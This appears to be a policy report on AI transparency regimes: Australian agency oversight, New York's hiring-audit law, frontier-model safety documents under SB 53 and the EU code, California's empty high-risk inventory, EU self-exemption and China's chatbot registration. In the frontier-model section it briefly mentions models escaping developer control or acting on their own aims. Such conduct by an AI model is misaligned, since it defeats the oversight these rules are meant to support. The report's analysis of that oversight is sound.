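The registers are not public by default, and Weatherall and colleagues note that agencies don't have to mention them or the impact assessments in their transparency statements. The researchers want the government to change this.

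It is too early to judge version 2.0. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies 12 months, until mid-December 2026, to name their use case owners and begin assessing new uses. They have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones.

### A committee that can only advise

In June 2026 the government set up an AI Review Committee to look at risky proposals before launch. Its six members all come from government bodies and include the privacy commissioner and the general manager of the national AI Safety Institute. The head of the DTA chairs it. Another member is the Tax Office's chief data officer, a post the office made its accountable official in 2024. Johnson reports that the government had earlier scrapped plans for an advisory body of AI experts after spending almost A$200,000 on the search for members.

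According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), the committee gives non-binding advice on new uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, and on others that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review serious incidents, but only after the agency involved has finished its own response.

The committee goes by the risk rating after safeguards, so it can miss systems that were first rated high-risk. Suppose the benefits office rates its fraud model high-risk, then lowers the rating to medium because investigators check each flagged claim. The office must still email the DTA, which goes by the first rating, but the committee would not see the model unless the office volunteered it. An office could therefore avoid the committee's scrutiny by overestimating how much its investigators reduce the risk.

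New South Wales has a separate committee with the same name, and the Audit Office of NSW describes one of its first cases. In July 2024 the state's transport agency began using AI to scan roadside photographs for drivers without seatbelts. The contract included privacy protections, parliament changed the law before the launch, and at least three people check each suspected offence before a fine goes out. The deployment was careful, but the Audit Office credits the privacy controls to the agency's work with its lawyers and the privacy commissioner, and doesn't report any changes made by the committee. The agency was also building on its existing cameras for detecting mobile phone use, so it already had experience of using images to enforce road rules.

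The federal committee had held its first meeting by mid-July 2026, according to Poole. She urged agencies to seek its advice early enough to shape the design of systems, "not just endorse them at the end". She didn't mention any system that the committee had changed, but it had barely had time to change one.

### Officers for adoption

Australia has also copied the American title of chief AI officer. Agencies had to appoint one from their existing senior staff by July 2026, and by 22 May they had notified the government of 42 appointments, according to the Department of Finance. The chief AI officer leads the agency's adoption of AI, while the accountable official oversees compliance with the policy, though one person may do both jobs.

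Social Cyber's *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* (2025), an editorial on the new roles, warns that combining the role with another senior post could leave too little time for AI, while splitting it among several people could blur who is accountable. It also describes an odd sequence in which agencies had to settle their position on AI within six months of December 2025, before the deadline for appointing the person who would lead it.

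Some agencies appointed officials before they needed them. The office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, which oversees Australia's spy agencies, has a chief AI officer but, according to its statement, has not yet begun to use AI in its core work.

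## Do companies comply when they must publish audits and safety documents?

An Australian agency risks little by publishing a transparency statement, because it can keep the wording vague. New York City requires riskier disclosures from private employers, who must publish figures on how their hiring software treats applicants of different races and sexes. Few employers have published any, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. The largest AI developers must now publish safety documents too, but there is little evidence of the effects because the rules are so new.

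### What a New York employer has to publish

New York City passed its rule, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs at a New York office, including remote jobs attached to one. DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes such a tool as software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score or classify people, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The law covers using these tools to screen CVs, even if a person makes the final choice, but not to search for people to invite to apply.

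The word "substantially" has a narrow meaning here. According to the law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it applies only when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached.

An employer may start or keep using such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The company that sells the software has no duties under the law, although it may commission its own audit.

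The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group scoring above the median. Under US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination.

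Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it lets an employer whose tool scores 0.5 post the result and keep using the tool. DCWP warns that other anti-discrimination laws still apply, which gives employers a reason to worry about what their own audits show.

A first violation costs $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A year of unlawful use at the top rate would cost $547,500. The total could be higher, because the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

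### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites and job listings for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers then checked what the students found and wrote to the employers, which turned up two more audits. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 with New York jobs open at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

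The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

Even so, 5% is a low figure for software that surveys suggest is widespread. It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can know that. An employer with no audit on its site may be in any of these positions:

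- it uses no such tool;
- it has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and is keeping it private;
- it notifies applicants by email or post;
- it has posted the documents somewhere the students didn't find.

Some of these are breaches and some are lawful. The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, so they can't calculate the compliance rate.

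The third position is probably common. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letter, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but the law lets each employer decide whether it is covered, and that depends on how its recruiters use a score, which outsiders can't see. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would be required to have it audited. One company posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

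Software vendors and large employers had lobbied for that narrow definition. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. They found that civil society groups repeatedly asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry asked the city to keep the test, and it did.

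### The cost of posting a bad result

Under Local Law 144, the loss from what an organisation reveals (L in the compliance formula p × F + B > C + L) is unusually large for some employers, because the ratio they post is the same statistic that a regulator or rejected applicant would use to argue discrimination.

Suppose an employer has already paid for an audit that shows an impact ratio of 0.7 for Black applicants. Posting the audit costs almost nothing, but the employer's lawyers see a 10% chance that it leads to a lawsuit costing $1 million, which is an expected cost of $100,000. If the city has a 5% chance of noticing that the audit is missing, the expected fine is about $27,000, based on the $547,500 maximum. Even with $5,000 of goodwill from posting, the employer would be about $68,000 worse off than if it didn't post. The employer would post only if the chance of detection rose above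 about 17%.

An employer with impact ratios near 1 faces hardly any legal risk from publishing its audit, so if employers weigh that risk when deciding whether to publish, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The evidence is consistent with employers withholding unfavourable audits, but doesn't prove that they do. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Another employer took down an audit that had shown low ratios for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

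Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, seem to contradict this. Their larger collection, which runs to November 2024, covers 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the gap comes from the unit of counting. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so nine low ones could be spread over as many as nine of the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed. Still, many employers evidently did publish a low figure. Either their lawyers thought the risk of a lawsuit was lower than in the example above, or the employers thought nobody would notice one bad ratio among thirty. A low ratio probably would go unnoticed, since the students struggled even to find the audits.

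### What the published audits contain

Readers often learn little about an employer from the audit it posts. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same software, and Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to know how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to report results from the same analyses.

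Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data, and about 16% of the reports relied on it. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

Missing information is a bigger problem, because it affects most of the audits. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several had more unknown applicants than known ones. The law lets auditors leave these people out of the ratios as long as they report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move a result. For any group:

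lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

In an invented audit, a tool advances 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.08. The same audit could therefore describe a tool that breaks the four-fifths rule or one that favours women.

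If every applicant with missing demographic data belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers consider this worst case unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high for documents that some employers and vendors present as proof of fairness. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

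Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work in or around these audits, and their accounts explain some of the gaps. Employers must get the audit done, but vendors hold the data and have no legal duty to share it. One auditor described having to be aggressive with vendors. Another said a client with no gender data assumed a 50/50 split because about half the national population is male. The city's rules forbid inferring such data, but interviewees reported that it happens.

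The interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some thought it acceptable to advise a client on fixing a tool and then audit it, whereas others declined to call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice. Letting advisers audit makes the audit less independent, but it means the auditor can suggest fixes. The law requires neither advice nor fixes.

### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

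The city could have corrected much of this by reading the audits, but when the department reviewed 32 companies, it found one problem. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper. Their December 2025 report called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

The comparison is worse for the city than it first looks, because the city took its 32 names from the Cornell study and an American Civil Liberties Union tracker, and these companies had already posted an audit. A company that posted nothing, perhaps because its result was bad, would not have been in the sample. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the 17 possible breaches concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and the way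 the company had posted the results. If the state auditors were right about all 17, the city had roughly a one in 17 chance of noticing a breach even when it had opened the employer's file.

For everyone else the city relied on complaints. The state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Before complaining, a rejected applicant would also have to suspect that software was involved, which is hard if the employer failed to send the required notice.

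The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why there were so few complaints, to look for offenders on its own initiative, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. A department that waits for complaints leaves p in the formula near zero for an employer that stays silent. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits, so they have some interest in stricter enforcement, but they report the department's refusals as well as its promises.

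Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025, and the state auditors described enforcement actions as rare. This may have changed since. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, and the mayor has given it more staff and money. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. If companies do so, the law would have a small effect on their behaviour even before any fine.

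### Did any employer change or drop a tool?

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. That is a change in deployment, step 4 on the five-step scale, and few of the AI rules examined so far have had such a direct effect. However, it is one of 26 replies, it is self-reported, and the change applied only to New York jobs.

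It is unknown whether New York applicants gained from it (step 5). Recruiters who read every CV themselves may be more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to audit their recruiters.

Other employers may have changed how they use the software without telling anyone. A company can avoid the law by giving the software's score less weight than, say, the interview. If its recruiters really do this, the tool has less influence over people's careers. If the company only rewrites its policy, the tool's influence stays the same, and outsiders can't tell which has happened. Wright and colleagues would close this loophole by covering any tool that outputs a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would produce more audits, but it would also remove the incentive to rely on the score less.

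The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have dropped the tool, and some may have decided that nobody was checking. Most audits omit the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it, so readers can't tell what happened.

There is better, though still anecdotal, evidence of changed internal checks (step 3). One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients would first insist they must have sent the wrong data, then eventually accept the result. The same auditor thought that the law, despite its faults, had led clients to think about responsible AI. Several other auditors sold extra help with data governance as a result of the audits. But auditors have a reason to believe that their work improves their clients, and they described no tool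 that a client fixed after an audit.

### Safety documents from the largest developers

Employers covered by Local Law 144 mostly use software that others built. Newer rules apply to the companies that build frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These rules call for documents about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

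California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, secure their models against theft and govern this work internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

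The most important provision requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Before 2026, a company that broke its published safety policy risked embarrassment. In California, it now also risks a penalty from the state's attorney general. But the company writes the framework itself, so the requirement gives it a reason to promise less. It may also revise the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

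Late changes to New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, brought it close to the Californian law, and it requires much the same documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties, and signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets them. Most of the big American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

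| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with the risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
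| Who answers | The company | The company | The company, which must allocate responsibility for risk within its management |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 doesn't require an executive to sign the framework, so it creates no accountable official in the sense used for government agencies. The European code comes closer, because signatories must assign managers to oversee, take responsibility for and check their handling of systemic risk, though the public may not learn who these managers are. The full European model report goes to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, whose staff can ask questions about it. The Dutch and Australian disclosures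 mostly lack a knowledgeable reader with the power to demand answers.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a developer above California's $500 million threshold. F therefore hardly matters in the formula, and a developer's choice will depend on reputation, how lawyers could use an admission, and whether customers care.

### What changed when the documents became compulsory

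Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies on catastrophic risk in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. For these companies, SB 53 mostly gave legal force to a kind of document they already had, so a framework published in January 2026 is weak evidence of the law's effect. The law may have mattered more for rivals that had published less.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the Californian law and kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Competition is as plausible a reason for the rewrite as the law. But a company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one a court might read.

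The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, provides a baseline from just before the Californian law. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including about training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly scored companies, so it does not show that every developer became more secretive. Even so, voluntary disclosure had not been improving.

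The new laws will probably raise some of these scores and leave others unchanged. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk but not the sources of training data, which are among the things developers disclose least. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly on the index.

In an early dispute over these documents, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used OpenAI's published safety framework to accuse the company of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over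 long periods, which it did not believe this one could do.

The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both its rule and its rating of the model, which is an example of the action cycle. But the model was already on sale, and OpenAI was interpreting an ambiguous sentence that it had written itself.

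## Does it matter who decides what is registered, and when?

OpenAI answered the Midas Project by interpreting a sentence OpenAI had written. Many organisations subject to AI rules have a similar advantage, because they decide whether the rules cover their own systems. In California, this self-classification produced an empty state inventory. The European Union also lets companies classify their own systems, but it asks them to leave a public record when they exempt themselves. In China, a regulator decides which chatbots the public may use. This has delayed launches, though much of what the regulator checks is political content.

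### California's empty inventory

A 2023 law requires California's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of the state's "high-risk automated decision systems". These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions on housing, education, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. For the first edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

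Coverage was therefore 0% if at least one such system existed, and reporters quickly found candidates. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, pointed out that the corrections department gives most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending. The unemployment agency had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters, and over the 2020 Christmas holidays it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. This case resembles the invented benefits office's fraud model, but on a much larger scale.

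The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law themselves and "I only know what they report back up to us". Some agencies may have read it narrowly in good faith. Unemployment benefits, for instance, are not among the six areas the law names, although the word "including" suggests that the six are only examples.

The second edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. Three are for prisoners and parolees, two check students for cheating or AI-written essays, and one is the unemployment agency's fraud tool. Khari Johnson notes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had used COMPAS, one of the six, for at least a decade.

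The department attributes the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But its report describes meetings only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those meetings could confirm or remove a reported system, but they couldn't uncover one at the 165 agencies that answered "none" from the start. Press coverage is at least as good an explanation, since four of the six systems belong to the two departments that CalMatters had named a year earlier.

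The meetings did lead six agencies to withdraw seven of the 15 systems that agencies had reported. Most of these withdrawals look right. One was a cybersecurity tool, and another was a camera system whose automated features the agency had switched off. Agencies that classify their own systems evidently report some that don't belong, as well as leaving out some that do.

Some of the new entries are useful to outsiders. According to one, prisoners with the highest score on a reoffending tool can't join certain community programmes, and anyone who disputes an automated score must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The state university admits that outside studies found its AI-writing detector more likely to flag non-native English speakers. The unemployment agency, which had refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud tool, now confirms that it does.

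That puts California at step 2 of the five-step scale, an informative filing. Nothing in the inventory shows that an agency changed a system because of it. In October 2025 the state university dropped a trial of a chatbot for screening job applicants, but the inventory entry gives no reason.

### How a European provider exempts itself

The EU's AI Act combines self-classification with a launch condition. According to Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, companies must enter high-risk systems in a central database before switching them on. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, works out whether a system is high-risk roughly as follows:

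1. It checks whether the intended use is on the Act's list, which includes uses in schools, policing, the management of workers and public benefits. If not, this registration duty doesn't apply.
2. If the use is listed, it checks whether the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. A listed system that does so is always high-risk.
3. If there is no profiling, it asks whether the system poses no significant risk because its role is limited. The system might perform a narrow procedural task, refine work that a person has finished, spot departures from past decisions without replacing a person's judgement, or prepare the ground for someone else's assessment.
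4. If one of these applies, the provider may treat the system as not high-risk. It must write down its reasoning before launch and make a short entry in the database.

Nobody has to approve the provider's reasoning in advance. National authorities can ask to see it afterwards, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The benefits office's fraud model should fail at step 2, because it evaluates individual claimants. A supplier keen to avoid the work could argue that the model scores claims, not people, and only does preparatory work for the investigators. This resembles the American argument that a score isn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

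The supplier's choice would also affect what the office must register. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system, and under the European Commission's *Annex VIII* their entry must summarise their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and privacy. If the supplier declares the model exempt, the office has no high-risk system to register, and the public loses that entry as well.

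### The fight over exempted systems

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they had judged exempt. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while campaigners and some legislators saw a loophole. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), warned that the change would give providers "an undesirable incentive" to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to.

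Their argument fits the New York evidence well. Outsiders there can't tell whether an employer is breaking the hiring law or isn't covered by it. A register of exemptions partly solves this, because an authority can read the claims and investigate the doubtful ones. It doesn't help when a provider decides its system falls outside the list, because the provider then files nothing.

Parliament and the member states restored the registration duty but simplified its content, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted two items from the entry for an exempted system. Statewatch's *Annex II* contains their original wording.

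| What the database would show | High-risk system | Exempted system, original Act | Exempted system, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, purpose and status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and how the system works | Yes | No | No |
| Countries where it is on sale or in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which ground for exemption the provider claims | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| A short summary of why the ground applies | Not applicable | Yes | No |
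| Separate entry by a public body that uses it | Yes | No | No |

The lawmakers' stated aim was to reduce the cost of registration. The saving looks small, because the provider must still write down its full reasoning before launch. Adding a short summary would have taken perhaps another hour, plus any legal fee for checking it. People who use the register lose more than providers save. A welfare-rights group, for example, will learn that a supplier considers its tool a "preparatory task" but will have to persuade a national authority to find out why.

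### Rules without a database

The same law postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. It did not postpone the separate article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty formally applied from 2 August 2026, but Henning reports that the Commission doesn't expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. Companies may therefore already be formally required to register in a database that hasn't opened, under a classification rule that isn't yet in force.

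The EU register can't have had any effect so far through people reading it. Companies could have changed their plans in anticipation of it, but no study has shown this.

The delay had practical reasons. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on what counts as high-risk and released a draft only in May. Asking thousands of companies to classify their own systems without guidance could easily have produced something like California's first inventory.

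The delay may still encourage organisations to deploy high-risk systems before the rules apply. Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits office that launched its fraud model in November 2027 would have more than two and a half extra years to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this is an incentive to launch the riskiest systems first, since they have the most obligations. He is probably right about the incentive, but it is unclear how many companies will act on it, because customers may prefer a product that already complies.

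### China's gate

China leaves much less to the provider. Since March 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has required companies to file their recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video or news story, if their online services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company submits its details, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days after the service launches.

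Generative AI is under tighter control. The CAC's interim measures of August 2023 require a security assessment as well as a filing for public services that could influence opinion, a condition officials interpret broadly. In practice, the regulator must register a chatbot before the company can open it to the general public. The company tests its model, submits the results through the regulator's provincial office, and lets officials test the model with their own questions.

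The public list of registered services gives the name of each product and company, and a registration number that the service must display. Only the regulator sees the rest, including the security self-assessment, information about training data and the test questions. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and local offices had registered another 159 applications that run on models already on the list.

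The first approvals are the clearest sign that the gate affects deployment. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but offered it only by invitation. On 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect, Baidu and several rivals opened their chatbots to everyone. Companies rarely finish competing products on the same day by chance, so the regulator's timetable almost certainly set the launch date. This change in deployment is step 4 on the scale, and it is better documented than most of the changes in Europe or Australia.

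Apple also removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese app store that summer, telling developers that such services needed a permit. A displayed registration number makes such checks easy, because the store can ask for the number instead of judging the app.

It is much harder to say whether the gate made anyone safer. In February 2024, China's information security standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks for developers to test. The list began with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, but also covered discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

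Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. So the rules have changed how products behave, but this change is censorship, which protects nobody from a faulty system. The same tests may also have reduced discriminatory or dangerous answers, but the regulator doesn't publish test results, so outsiders can't separate the two effects. A company that wants its licence has reason to work hardest on the political questions.

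China's registration requirement also covers a different kind of system from the European one. A Chinese benefits office that put a generative chatbot on its website would probably need to register it or build on a registered model. Its internal fraud score would fall outside these rules because no member of the public uses it and it can't influence public opinion, even though it can stop somebody's rent money.

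### Two ways to miss a system

A system can escape a register because the duty doesn't reach it or because its owner wrongly decides that it doesn't qualify. For a register where nobody corrects mistakes, coverage is roughly:

coverage = share of systems that the duty reaches × share of those that their owners classify correctly

Suppose a country has 100 high-risk systems, of which 60 were in use before the start date and 40 launch afterwards. The duty to register before launch applies only to the 40, and providers wrongly claim exemptions for a quarter of them, so coverage is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. If providers launch eight of the 40 early to beat the start date, the duty applies to only 32, and coverage falls to 24% at the same exemption rate.

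| Change to the rule | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Inspectors correct every false exemption | 32% |
| The duty also applies to existing systems | 75% |
| Both changes | 100% |

With these invented numbers, covering existing systems raises coverage far more than policing the exemptions. The American stop-use rule covers existing systems, and in 2030 the EU will cover those intended for public authorities. But coverage is the share of systems the duty reaches multiplied by the share of those that agencies register, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. In California's first inventory, the duty reached existing systems, but coverage was zero because every agency that had one misclassified it or left it out.

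A launch condition makes the owner answer the question before the system is in use, when "yes" is easiest to say. An agency that has relied on a fraud score for five years would have to admit by answering "yes" that it had failed to test the score, while a supplier with an unfinished product can still test it. But the condition doesn't ensure an honest answer, and by itself it gives the supplier a new reason to answer "no", because a "yes" now delays the sale.

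China avoids most of the misclassification by letting officials decide, but this requires many officials who can test models, and it lets them refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The EU's compromise, in which the provider decides and an authority may check, needs far fewer people. But it depends on someone reading the exemptions, and New York's experience with 32 companies gives reason to doubt that this will happen.

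### What a strict gate costs

Most of the work of registering a high-risk system in Europe is the testing, documentation and quality management that must come before the database entry. According to the 2026 amendments, this burden is heavier than lawmakers expected, largely because the standards that would have told companies how to comply were late. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the rules demand too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem.

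Such costs weigh most on small suppliers because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the company. If complying costs €50,000, that is 0.05% of annual sales for a supplier that sells €100 million a year, but 10% for one that sells €500,000. The small supplier may also run out of money while it waits for its first customer. A gate could therefore leave public bodies choosing among a few large suppliers.

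Lawmakers have tried to soften this. The EU offers small and medium-sized companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, and in 2026 it extended the relief to somewhat larger firms. In China, a developer that builds on a registered model can use the lighter local procedure. This spares a small company the full assessment but ties it to a model the CAC has approved.

Waiting can also hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. If the benefits office's new model is fairer than the investigators' hunches, a six-month delay means six more months of wrongly stopped payments. If the model is as bad as California's fraud scores were in 2020, the same delay could spare hundreds of thousands of people a missed payment. The delay is justified only if the checks can tell a good model from a bad one, and a database that accepts any completed entry can't do that.

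## What did lobbying registers change?

AI registers are only a few years old, but registers of lobbyists, people paid to influence legislators and officials, go back much further. The US federal government has relied on disclosure to control lobbying since 1938, and many other countries have followed. These registers have given journalists and researchers a lot of information, but there is hardly any evidence that they changed how organisations lobby, except by leading some lobbyists to deregister.

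### What a lobbying register is for

A lobbying register records who is trying to influence whom, and about what. Governments usually justify it with a version of the action cycle, in which citizens and journalists read the entries and this scrutiny deters corruption. According to UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, registration is closely tied to obligations, such as filing regular reports, and to rights, such as permanent access to government buildings. AI registers mostly impose such obligations without granting such rights.

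Suppose a brewery wants to weaken a bill that would restrict alcohol advertising. A lobbying register could lead to more registration, if the brewery signs up, and better information, if its entry shows which officials it met and what it asked for. It could also lead to different lobbying or policy, if the brewery drops a demand it would be embarrassed to defend in public or a minister gives it less of what it wants. Only this last result resembles a changed deployment decision (step 4 on the five-step scale).

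| | Who must register | What an entry shows | What pushes them to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Paid lobbyists who spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying | Clients, issues, the parts of government contacted, money | Civil and criminal penalties, which prosecutors rarely seek |
| European Union | Organisations that want certain kinds of access | The organisation, its lobbyists and its spending | Top officials won't meet the unregistered |
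| Britain | Consultants who lobby for clients | The consultants' clients | A legal duty |
| Ireland | Companies, charities, interest groups and consultants | The subject and the officials contacted, but no money | A legal duty, enforceable since 2017 |

### America's 20% rule

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, someone is a lobbyist only if a client pays them, they contact officials more than once, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend on that client over three months. Preparing for meetings counts towards the 20%.

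Suppose a former senator spends 30 hours in a quarter lobbying for a drug company. If she also gives the company 90 hours of general advice, lobbying is 25% of her 120 hours and she must register. If she gives it 130 hours of advice, lobbying is about 19% of her time and she doesn't have to register, although she has lobbied just as much. She does the calculation herself and nobody checks it.

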